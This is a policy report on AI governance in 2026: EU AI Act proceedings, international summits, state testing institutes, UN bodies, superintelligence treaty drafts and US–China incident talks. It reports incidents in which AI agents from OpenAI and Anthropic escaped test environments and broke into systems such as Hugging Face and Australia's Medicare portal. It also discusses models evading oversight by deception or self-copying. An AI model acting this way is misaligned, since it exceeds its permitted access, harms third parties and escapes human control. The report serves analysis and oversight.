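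The Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European organisations and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments. It received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the replies. So far the Commission has used the rules only to ask questions, and has not fined any company or ordered one to withdraw a model.

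### Models that never go on sale

The proceedings may depend on whether the act covers a model that its developer is still testing. Product law normally applies once a product goes on sale. The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that a second clause exempts research before release from the whole act.

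A Commission official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face attack. Some lawyers disagree, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. They seem to be right on this point, because the act defines placing on the market as making a model available for the first time, and a model that breaks into a company's computers has not been made available to anyone.

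The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which covers risks that "may stem from the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use. Those words would mean little if everything before release were exempt. On this reading, a developer that puts a model on sale in the EU is also responsible for how it handled the model beforehand. The preamble gives this reading some support, though it cannot override the law's articles. It exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service, but adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

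Release dates could settle part of the dispute. If a model was already on sale in Europe when it broke into another company, the exclusion for research before release would not protect its developer. Anadolu Agency described only one of the three Anthropic models involved as internal.

The hardest case is a model the developer never intends to sell. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁶ operations, uses it for a year to automate its own research and sells Europeans only a smaller model that the first one helped design. The act covers the smaller model. The Commission could argue that the larger model was essential to a product on the European market, but the company would reply that the larger model was a research tool nobody outside could use. No court has ruled on this. California's SB 53 deals with internal use more clearly, though its duties are lighter.

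This gap matters a great deal for existential risk, because recursive self-improvement would begin inside a company. The duty to notify the Commission helps a little because it can apply before training is complete, but a company that doesn't plan to sell the model could argue that this duty doesn't apply either. Developers could also keep their most capable models out of Europe. They would lose customers, and Europeans would be in just as much danger from a model that escaped in California.

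### What the Omnibus changed

While the Commission prepared to enforce the rules on models, EU lawmakers postponed much of the rest of the act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026. The law delayed the rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

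The amendments in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) make one change to the chapter on models. They remove the Commission's power to approve a code of practice and give it general validity throughout the EU. This makes it harder to impose the code's details on a company such as Meta, although the Commission can still write common rules if it finds the code inadequate. The amendments leave the threshold, the duties in Article 55 and the fines for model developers unchanged.

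The AI Office now has sole responsibility for most AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, which would include ChatGPT. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff when overseeing those systems. The leading American laboratories do most of their training outside the EU, so inspectors would probably learn more about products than about research.

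The EU has postponed its rules against biased recruitment software while enforcing those on loss of control. The technical standards for high-risk systems were late, and businesses had complained about costs. The duties on models had already been in force for a year, so lawmakers could keep them by doing nothing. The delay therefore need not mean that concern about catastrophe crowds out present harms, though critics who hold that view might see it as confirmation. Lawmakers could still act quickly on a present harm, as the new ban on sexual images shows. In January the Commission had opened an investigation into X over such images made with its Grok tool, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

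### Too heavy or too weak

European companies have repeatedly complained about the act. In June 2023 more than 150 executives, from companies including Siemens and Airbus, warned that the Parliament's draft would harm Europe's competitiveness. In 2025 the heads of more than 40 companies, including Mistral, asked for a two-year delay that would have applied to the rules on models.

The complaint is stronger against the high-risk rules, which affect thousands of businesses, than against the systemic-risk rules. Few European companies train models with more than 10²⁵ operations, and Mistral signed the code anyway. A more serious objection is the indirect effect: American developers may release models later in Europe, and a growing European start-up would have to meet testing and security requirements just as it began to catch up. Virkkunen herself wants Europe to build its own models faster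 so that it does not depend on American and Chinese ones. The Commission can raise the threshold without a new law if cheaper computing brings too many ordinary models above it.

The opposite criticism is that the rules leave too much to the companies. Companies choose their own limits on risk, can release a model without anyone's approval, and report to the AI Office under confidentiality rules. California, by contrast, requires large developers to publish their frameworks. Confidentiality lets a company tell a regulator about weaknesses that it could not safely publish, but outsiders must then trust the AI Office to read the reports carefully.

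Its capacity to do so is limited. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigns for stricter risk management, wants the office to concentrate on the few developers of the most capable models. She expects the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years, and warns against neglecting loss of control or biological risks just because they have produced no visible "warning shot". She said this in late July, days after the attack on Hugging Face, which many people would count as a warning shot.

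American pressure could make the Commission more cautious. After it fined Google €890 million under a different law in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened "substantial" tariffs, according to The Next Web. A fine on OpenAI or Anthropic would risk the same reaction, and the companies could contest it in court by arguing that the models were still being tested. An agreement to isolate their test agents better and admit outside evaluators would be easier to defend, and the act allows the Commission to make such commitments binding.

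## Summits, AI institutes and the United Nations

Britain's AI Security Institute relied on voluntary cooperation to test Claude Mythos Preview, because it had no legal right to see the model. Most international work on existential risk from AI also depends on such cooperation. Since 2023 governments have held four AI summits, founded institutes to test models and set up a scientific panel at the United Nations (UN). These bodies can study the risk and publish their findings, but they cannot order a company to stop.

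### Four summits

| Summit | Catastrophic harm | Loss of control | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models | "Unintended issues of control" | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | "Severe" risks, such as help with chemical or biological weapons | Models that evade human oversight | 27 countries and the EU; China attended but did not sign |
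| Paris, February 2025 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union; the US and UK declined |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | 87 countries and two international organisations, including the US, UK and China |

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) does not contain the words "extinction" or "existential", although Rishi Sunak, who hosted the summit, had discussed existential threats with AI executives in May that year. The signatories promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies, which could differ.

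Governments came closest to the researchers' warnings in Seoul. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024) describes models that might escape oversight by deceiving people, getting around safeguards or copying themselves without permission. Ministers also said they would identify the thresholds at which such risks became severe, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. China attended the ministers' meetings but did not join the agreements, according to MLex (2024).

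The Paris statement contained no thresholds. It praised the two earlier summits for their work on safety, then focused on access to AI, jobs and the environment. According to Business Standard (2025), the United States and Britain were the two big countries that refused to sign, for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned against excessive regulation. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. China did sign in Paris (*From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025).

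The New Delhi declaration, published by the AI Impact Summit (2026), no longer even uses the word "safety". It refers to "security" and endorses "industry-led voluntary measures". Most of it is about sharing computing resources, training workers and using AI for economic growth. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) notes that the summit was the first in the series to be held in a developing country. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". Companies also made new voluntary promises at the summit, the first of which was to share data on how people use AI, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026).

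The number of signatories roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while the text on catastrophe disappeared. The larger number of signatories can't fully explain the change. Agreement among more countries usually means a vaguer text, but India and Indonesia had both signed the Seoul statement, which included a passage on deception and self-copying. The change of US government in January 2025 probably mattered more, as did the hosts' interests, since France and India both wanted investment in their own AI industries. All four summits took place before AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so the New Delhi text is weak evidence of what the same governments would sign now.

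### Whether companies kept their Seoul promises

Sixteen companies made a separate set of promises in Seoul. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024), each agreed to publish a safety framework before the French summit. The framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain what the company would do if a model reached them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below its thresholds. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that the signatories included firms from the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promises but said regulation would have to accompany them.

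When the deadline arrived in February 2025, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the 16 had not fulfilled every part of the promise. Four more companies had joined by the end of that year. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that 12 of the 20 had published a framework. Of the other eight, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices, and six had published nothing of the kind. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework. Mistral in France and Inflection AI in the United States had not either. About ten months after the deadline, ten of the original 16 companies had published one.

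*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Measures against loss of control were particularly weak, since most companies described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would apply. Many frameworks say only that the company "may consider" important steps such as pausing development.

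These scores call for some caution. Stelling and her co-authors did this work at SaferAI, which wants stricter rules, and they acknowledge that low marks may be natural in a field this young. They checked whether a document contained a commitment, and did not assess its quality or whether the company kept it. But they also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

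Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measure their risk relative to competitors, which can loosen standards even if every company follows its own rules. Suppose two companies each allow themselves to release a model up to 5% more dangerous than the most dangerous one already on the market. If they take turns releasing models at that limit, the tenth will be 63% more dangerous than the model they started from.

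The promise to stop has fared worst. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause unilaterally, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The companies can cite the Seoul text, which allowed their approaches to "evolve" if they explained the changes publicly. But that provision covers how a company meets its commitments, and it is hard to read it as permission to carry on above a threshold because a rival has done so. The institute campaigns for strict rules, but the changes it describes appear in the companies' own documents.

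### How a state institute tests a model

A state AI institute tests models so that officials do not have to rely on what developers tell them. The British one works roughly like this:

1. It agrees access with the developer, often before release. It may ask for a version with some safeguards switched off, to learn what the model can do as well as what it refuses to do.
2. Its staff choose which dangers to look for and build tests, such as biology questions, simulated networks to break into, or tasks that an agent would need to complete to copy itself.
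3. They give the model good tools and instructions, because a half-hearted attempt would understate its abilities, and compare the results with what human experts can do.
4. They send their findings to the developer, which can strengthen its safeguards and still decides by itself whether to release the model.
5. The institute publishes some of the results, leaving out whatever would help an attacker or reveal the developer's secrets.

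Lack of time is a serious limit at the third step. Suppose an agent escapes its test environment in one run out of 1,000. An institute that has time for only 300 runs before release has a 74% chance of never seeing an escape. With 3,000 runs, that chance falls to about 5%. A developer that grants access only a week before launch can make a dangerous model look safe without hiding anything.

### Two institutes drop the word "safety"

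In 2023 Britain created a £100 million taskforce on frontier models and turned it into the AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit. The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute the same week, inside the standards agency NIST. At Bletchley, ten governments, the EU and most of the leading developers discussed testing models together before release (UK government, *Safety Testing*, 2023). China was not part of that group. In Seoul the same governments agreed to the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release.

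In February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. This is a fairly good example for critics who say that talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms, although the reason ministers gave was national security, not extinction. The institute continued its research on loss of control. In December 2025 it reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested.

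The American institute changed more. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He wanted it to help companies develop voluntary standards, examine demonstrable risks such as hacking and biological weapons, assess foreign AI systems, and oppose foreign regulation that burdened American firms. That autumn it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A body that compares American models with Chinese ones can still find dangers, but it has less reason to look for those that both share. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 left it to the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models need a pre-release review.

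### British expertise without legal powers

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The government repeated the idea in vaguer terms in that July's King's Speech, which sets out its plans for legislation. It then postponed the bill several times, despite lobbying by groups such as ControlAI, and the bill had still not appeared when a parliamentary committee examined the subject in autumn 2026.

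The institute therefore has to keep on good terms with the companies it tests. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow. There are reasonable grounds for keeping this arrangement, since companies may show more to a partner than to an inspector who can fine them, and voluntary access gave Britain an early look at Mythos that the EU did not get. But a company can withdraw access, and it is most likely to do so when it has something to hide.

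On 18 November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee, whose members come from three parties, found ten gaps in Britain's protection. The country has no legal right of access to models, no compulsory incident reporting, no independent check on developers' safety claims and no power to stop a dangerous system. The committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament.

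The committee did not want to turn AISI into a regulator. Under the proposal described in the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept, AISI would supply the evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the limits. The regulator could require outside checks, pause risky training and testing, block a release or suspend a service. Keeping AISI separate would leave companies at least some reason to keep talking openly to it, although they would know that its evidence might be used to regulate them.

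The power to pause training goes further than anything in the American state laws and covers internal use, which the EU's act handles badly. Its reach would be limited because most of the leading developers train their models in the United States. It would directly affect at least Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, but might also give the company a reason to move work abroad. The power to block a release in Britain is easier to enforce but does less to prevent loss of control, since an agent can escape from a laboratory even if it is never released.

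Less than two weeks later, on 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that AI was advancing towards systems that could build themselves without human control, and called this a "dangerous tipping point", according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He had just received a letter from AISI about the growing risks, and asked the institute to publish it. A cyberattack had also hit the Department for Work and Pensions. AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to Burnham when he took office in July, according to the Financial Times, as quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*

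The letter shows how an institute without legal powers can still have influence. Its staff had seen the models, and a prime minister is more likely to believe his own officials than a campaign group. The measures that followed were mostly plans and proposals. Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI. He also wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" under which humans keep control of AI, developers report incidents and independent experts check their work. The G20 cannot bind its members, however. 10 Downing Street says that he has asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluations, but AISI remains as dependent on the companies' consent as before.

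### How the International AI Safety Report handles disagreement

The Bletchley summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs. An interim version appeared for the Seoul summit in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 before Paris, and the second in February 2026 before New Delhi. The report summarises research for governments and does not recommend policies.

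Loss of control is the hardest subject in the International AI Safety Report because the contributors disagree about it. The first full edition set out three opinions. Some experts consider loss of control implausible, some think it likely, and some give it a modest probability but think it deserves attention because it would be so severe. The contributors agreed much more about the present. In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues still saw no immediate risk of loss of control from the systems of the time.

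This wording is honest but gives officials little to act on, because it omits how many experts hold each opinion and what probability counts as modest. The UN's climate panel attaches numbers to such words. "Likely", for example, means a probability of at least 66%. Climate scientists can base those numbers on measurements and tested models. No comparable data exist for loss of control, so a figure might suggest more knowledge than anyone has. Every government can also find support among the three opinions for what it already wanted to do. A minister who wants to wait can quote the experts who find the danger implausible, and one who wants a law can quote the rest.

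### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution creating two bodies, one of which is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve three-year terms and don't represent their governments. No more than two may come from the same country. The panel assesses AI's opportunities as well as its risks, and must write an annual report that informs policy without prescribing it. Its mandate excludes military uses, so it can't study what might happen if armies hand over decisions to AI. The General Assembly approved the members in February 2026, with the United States voting against.

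The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is an annual meeting where governments, companies and others discuss the panel's findings. It cannot adopt rules. The resolution scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027.

The panel's work overlaps a good deal with the *International AI Safety Report*. The panel has the advantage of legitimacy, because nearly every country had a vote on its creation and membership, but the disadvantage of a much wider subject, which includes development and inequality as well as loss of control. One of its early outputs was a brief on misaligned AI agents, a danger that the summits had stopped mentioning. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) links to the brief in connection with the attack on Hugging Face. On 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York, the panel warned that current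 safeguards were "unravelling", according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026).

On the same day, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" in his farewell speech, and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The 22-country declaration brought loss of control back into an official text after the New Delhi text had left it out, but a quarter as many countries backed it.

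### Three chief executives at the Security Council

On 23 September Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council. Aguirre reports that they asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had both broken into other people's systems before the briefing, and one of the two companies had hacked Hugging Face.

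The council is the only UN body that can impose binding duties on every member state. It used that power over technology in 2004, when it required all states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. The briefing put AI on the council's agenda but did not bring a binding decision any closer. The United States and the four other permanent members can each veto a resolution, and Trump had ruled out international control the day before.

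Görgen doubts that the companies wanted governments to write the rules. He reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been meeting since July to plan their own standards body, which would decide, among other things, how companies report incidents. OpenAI's own reporting record lends some support to his criticism. It learned in August that one of its agents had got into Australia's Medicare portal, but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, through a public mailbox. An industry body could still be useful, since companies know their own systems and could agree on a reporting format much faster than the UN. But it would be a poor substitute for a public authority, because it would have an incentive to define a reportable incident narrowly.

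### Whether extinction is a rich country's worry

At these meetings, many lower-income countries give priority to getting computing power, training and models that work in their languages. Fortune reports that many people came to New Delhi hoping to keep AI's benefits from going to a few American and Chinese companies. From this point of view, a government that cannot provide reliable electricity has little reason to assign its few diplomats to work on a hypothetical catastrophe. Some also suspect that safety rules would preserve the lead of the countries that already have the technology. Restrictions on downloadable models would hurt lower-income countries most, since they are the least able to train their own.

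The obvious reply is that extinction would kill everyone, and that poorer countries would find it hardest to recover from a lesser disaster. An escaped agent can also cross borders, as Australia's experience showed. Most of the proposed duties would apply to very few companies. A threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, for example, would not cover a university in Nairobi or a start-up in Lagos.

Some poorer countries have also accepted the concern. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed at both Bletchley and Seoul, endorsing the strongest official language on loss of control that any summit has produced. The objection is more convincing when it is about power, because countries that share the risk have reason to want a say. Görgen takes the agent incidents very seriously, but he complains that most of the world was absent when American companies and the White House decided who would supervise the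 models.

They have few ways to get one. Aguirre wants every country to bar companies that do not meet basic safety requirements. The EU could change a company's behaviour this way, but a small, poor country would mostly deprive its own citizens of the product. A bargain might suit both sides better, with poorer countries supporting strict limits on frontier AI in return for access to tested models and computing power. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made a similar bargain, promising peaceful nuclear technology to states that renounced nuclear weapons. The Seoul statement listed both safety and inclusivity but did not make either depend on the other.

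## Treaty proposals and US–China talks

If one country banned superintelligence, developers elsewhere could still build it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone. If both countries paused without enforcing the limit elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. Several groups have therefore drafted treaties or called for them, but no government has signed one that limits AI training. The United States and China have agreed only to hold talks and to set up a way to warn each other about serious incidents.

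### Three proposals

Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, calls for an outright ban in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Persuasion magazine, 2026). Scher and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a detailed treaty. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people signed in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that nobody may cross.

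| | ControlAI's ban | MIRI's draft | Global Call for AI Red Lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Developing superintelligence | Developing superintelligence, large training runs and some research | "Universally unacceptable risks", which governments would define |
| Limit | No figure | New training above 10²⁴ operations; further training of existing models above 10²³ | No figure |
| Who inspects | A "trust but verify" system, without details | A joint technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors on site | Not specified |
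| Response to a breach | Export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation against outsiders | Extra monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military attack | "Robust enforcement mechanisms", without details |

Miotti does not say in his article how inspectors would recognise a system on its way to superintelligence. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, an earlier plan of his set a limit of 10²⁷ training operations. That is a thousand times MIRI's limit, so even people who want the same ban disagree widely about which models are dangerous.

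The organisers of the red lines call built it around the loss of "meaningful human control" rather than extinction, because they thought the word "extinction" would stop most heads of state and organisations from signing. They consider losing control a step towards most of the worst outcomes. Former heads of state and Nobel laureates signed as a result, but with less than a month left before the deadline, governments have not agreed on any red lines.

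Chinese and Western scientists had already proposed specific red lines in 2024, such as a ban on AI systems copying or improving themselves without human approval. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* also suggests denying access to global markets to countries whose rules fail an international audit.

MIRI's draft is the most precise of the three. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) and the full text describe the main steps:

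1. Within 120 days, each country finds every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. It moves them to declared facilities and registers them.
2. A developer that plans a training run above 10²² operations submits its code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run, and the developer may use only training methods on an approved list.
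3. The technical body can pause a run if the model shows worrying abilities.
4. A country accused of a breach has five days to answer. An executive council, initially just the United States and China, can then order more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions.
5. A country that wants to leave gives 12 months' notice, and the others may use that time to make sure it cannot build superintelligence afterwards.

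Scher and colleagues propose low limits on training. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed American pause has a threshold of 10²⁵. Under their limits, people could keep using existing models, but developers would need an exemption to train another as large as DeepSeek-R1. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows at what scale the danger begins, and they describe their numbers as guesses.

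They also accept that the agreement would mean giving up useful technology and America's lead, and that governments could abuse the monitoring of chips and researchers. They reply that a superintelligence controlled by one company would concentrate power far more than the monitoring would. This is a fair answer if superintelligence is coming soon and would obey its owners. Someone who doubts either point is being asked to accept surveillance now to prevent something that may never happen.

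Enforcement would be weakest against China and the United States, the two countries that matter most. The council acts by consensus, so either could block a finding against itself. Each could still act alone against the other on credible evidence, but a military strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country might start the catastrophe the treaty is supposed to prevent. If either cheated, the real penalty would probably be that the other resumed the AI race. Threats of sanctions or an attack would be more believable against a smaller country.

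A milder treaty might be easier to agree on. A forum post titled *new ai safety treaty paper out* summarises a proposal to require strict oversight of training above a compute threshold, including audits of models and information security. Governments could join without first accepting that nobody can build such systems safely.

### Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

| Treaty | What inspectors check | What made agreement possible | Where it failed |
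|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Uranium and plutonium in countries that have renounced nuclear weapons | Washington and Moscow both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb, and offered peaceful technology in return | India, Pakistan and Israel never joined; North Korea left and tested a bomb |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Declared stockpiles, and factories that could make weapons | The Cold War had ended, armies had little use for the weapons, and the chemical industry helped to design the inspections | Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013 |
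| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Nothing, because the treaty has no inspectors | The United States had given up its own weapons in 1969 | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme for years after signing |

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the most encouraging precedent for AI negotiators. Nuclear bombs require fissile material and frontier models require advanced chips, both of which are scarce and hard to produce. But Scher and colleagues point out that the treaty is generally credited only with keeping the number of nuclear powers lower than it might have been. They want a stricter agreement for AI because a single superintelligence could kill everyone. Miotti notes that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. This is weak evidence that treaties work, since the treaty took effect only in 1970 and fear of retaliation probably explains much of the restraint.

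The Biological Weapons Convention is a more worrying precedent. A laboratory can use much the same equipment to make a vaccine or a weapon, just as a data centre can run a chatbot or train a dangerous model. Negotiators tried for years to add inspections to the treaty, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001 because it doubted that inspectors would catch cheats and feared that they would expose companies' secrets. American AI companies could raise the same objections to Chinese inspectors who wanted to read their training code.

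Governments also lost far less by giving up chemical and biological weapons than they would by stopping the development of more capable AI, which earns money and helps armies. But no government gains from a system that kills its own people. Whether leaders see a treaty as in their country's interest therefore depends largely on whether they believe the warnings. President Trump has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

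Older agreements offer answers to some practical problems. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made countries scrap warships they already had, so there is precedent for setting a limit below the current maximum. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China claims the island and would object to its signing as a state. Taiwan isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits nuclear inspectors under an arrangement with the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest doing the same for AI.

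### What inspectors could see

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to monitor. Miotti notes that Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones on machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds. Inspectors could count new chips as they left the factory. Large data centres are also hard to hide, because they can use as much power as a small city. The Federation of American Scientists used freely available satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates.

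Even after locating the chips, inspectors would have to distinguish training a new model from running an old one. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher acknowledged that separating harmless AI work from dangerous work is difficult. Training increasingly involves letting a model attempt many tasks and rewarding its successes, and most of that process looks a lot like ordinary use. Scher and colleagues hope for tamper-resistant mechanisms built into the chips, but expect inspectors to need continuous physical access at first.

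Algorithms are much harder to detect than chips. A better training method can fit in a short file or in one researcher's memory, and it reduces the number of chips a dangerous model requires. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold on its own.

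MIRI's draft treaty restricts research as well as training, which is probably its most controversial feature. Enforcement depends on only thousands or tens of thousands of people having the necessary skills. To detect banned research, governments would interview these people, protect whistleblowers and use intelligence services. These methods would probably work less well in China, where a researcher who exposed a secret state project would run a far greater risk than in the United States. Washington might therefore trust the treaty less than Beijing would.

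### How a party might cheat

Suppose a government signs MIRI's agreement and then secretly trains a model with 10²⁵ operations, ten times the limit, over 100 days. If each H100 runs at about half its maximum speed, or 4.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the number of chips it needs is:

10²⁵ ÷ (4.9 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 2,400

At 2025 prices, 2,400 chips would cost about $75 million. With servers and cooling, they might draw 3 or 4 megawatts, roughly as much as a large hospital, so satellite images would be of little help. If the country owned a million such chips, the missing ones would be about 0.24% of the total, and the register's error rate would have to be below that for anyone to notice.

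The problem gets worse if research continues. If the number of chips needed for a given model falls to a third each year, the same model needs about 270 chips after two years and ten after five, which is fewer than the 16 that anyone could own without monitoring. A treaty that counted only chips would then fail even if its register were perfect.

A government could cheat in other ways, and each calls for a different kind of evidence:

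- It could keep chips off the register. Inspectors would need sales and factory records going back years, and the right to visit undeclared sites at short notice.
- It could train a model in a declared data centre while claiming to run an old one. Inspectors would need access to the machines and some way to check the work.
- It could split the training between many small clusters. The draft caps the speed of connections between unmonitored clusters, and restricts research on this kind of training.
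- It could develop better methods with small experiments and use them after leaving the treaty. Only people who knew about the project would be likely to reveal it.

Several imperfect methods can work well together. If five independent checks each had a 30% chance of finding a secret project, together they would have an 83% chance of finding it. A competent government would try to evade all five at once, so the real figure would probably be lower. But even a lower chance of detection might deter a government that valued the treaty.

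Detection also has to be fast. A country could expel the inspectors and openly start training in its declared data centres. A cluster of 20,000 H100s can perform 10²⁵ operations in about 12 days, so there would be little time for diplomacy after the five days allowed for an answer. Scher and colleagues considered proposing the destruction of the world's AI chips, which would give other countries years to respond, but decided against it to preserve the benefits of existing models.

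### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Standard calls these steps a foundation for a binding agreement. The foundation is modest, because the November understanding created no inspections and outsiders cannot tell how far a military commander relies on software. The understanding was also easy to accept, since neither country wanted to hand that decision to a machine.

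AI returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. He and Xi agreed on a formal dialogue, which the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the following week (SCMP, 2026). The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) describes plans for talks before Xi's return visit.

Xi's visit to Washington ended on 25 September with an agreement on a continuing dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which differ mainly in their terms. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", which China's State Council called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". Both said the dialogue would cover "risks and benefits". The White House promised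 the next exchange "by November 2026", and the State Council promised it "in November 2026".

The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. This difference could make any treaty on superintelligence harder to word.

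The announcement did not define an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent getting into computers in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo also points out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The United States has no federal law that does so, which means officials may not hear about an incident in time to use the channel. OpenAI took weeks to tell Australia that one of its agents had entered the Medicare portal.

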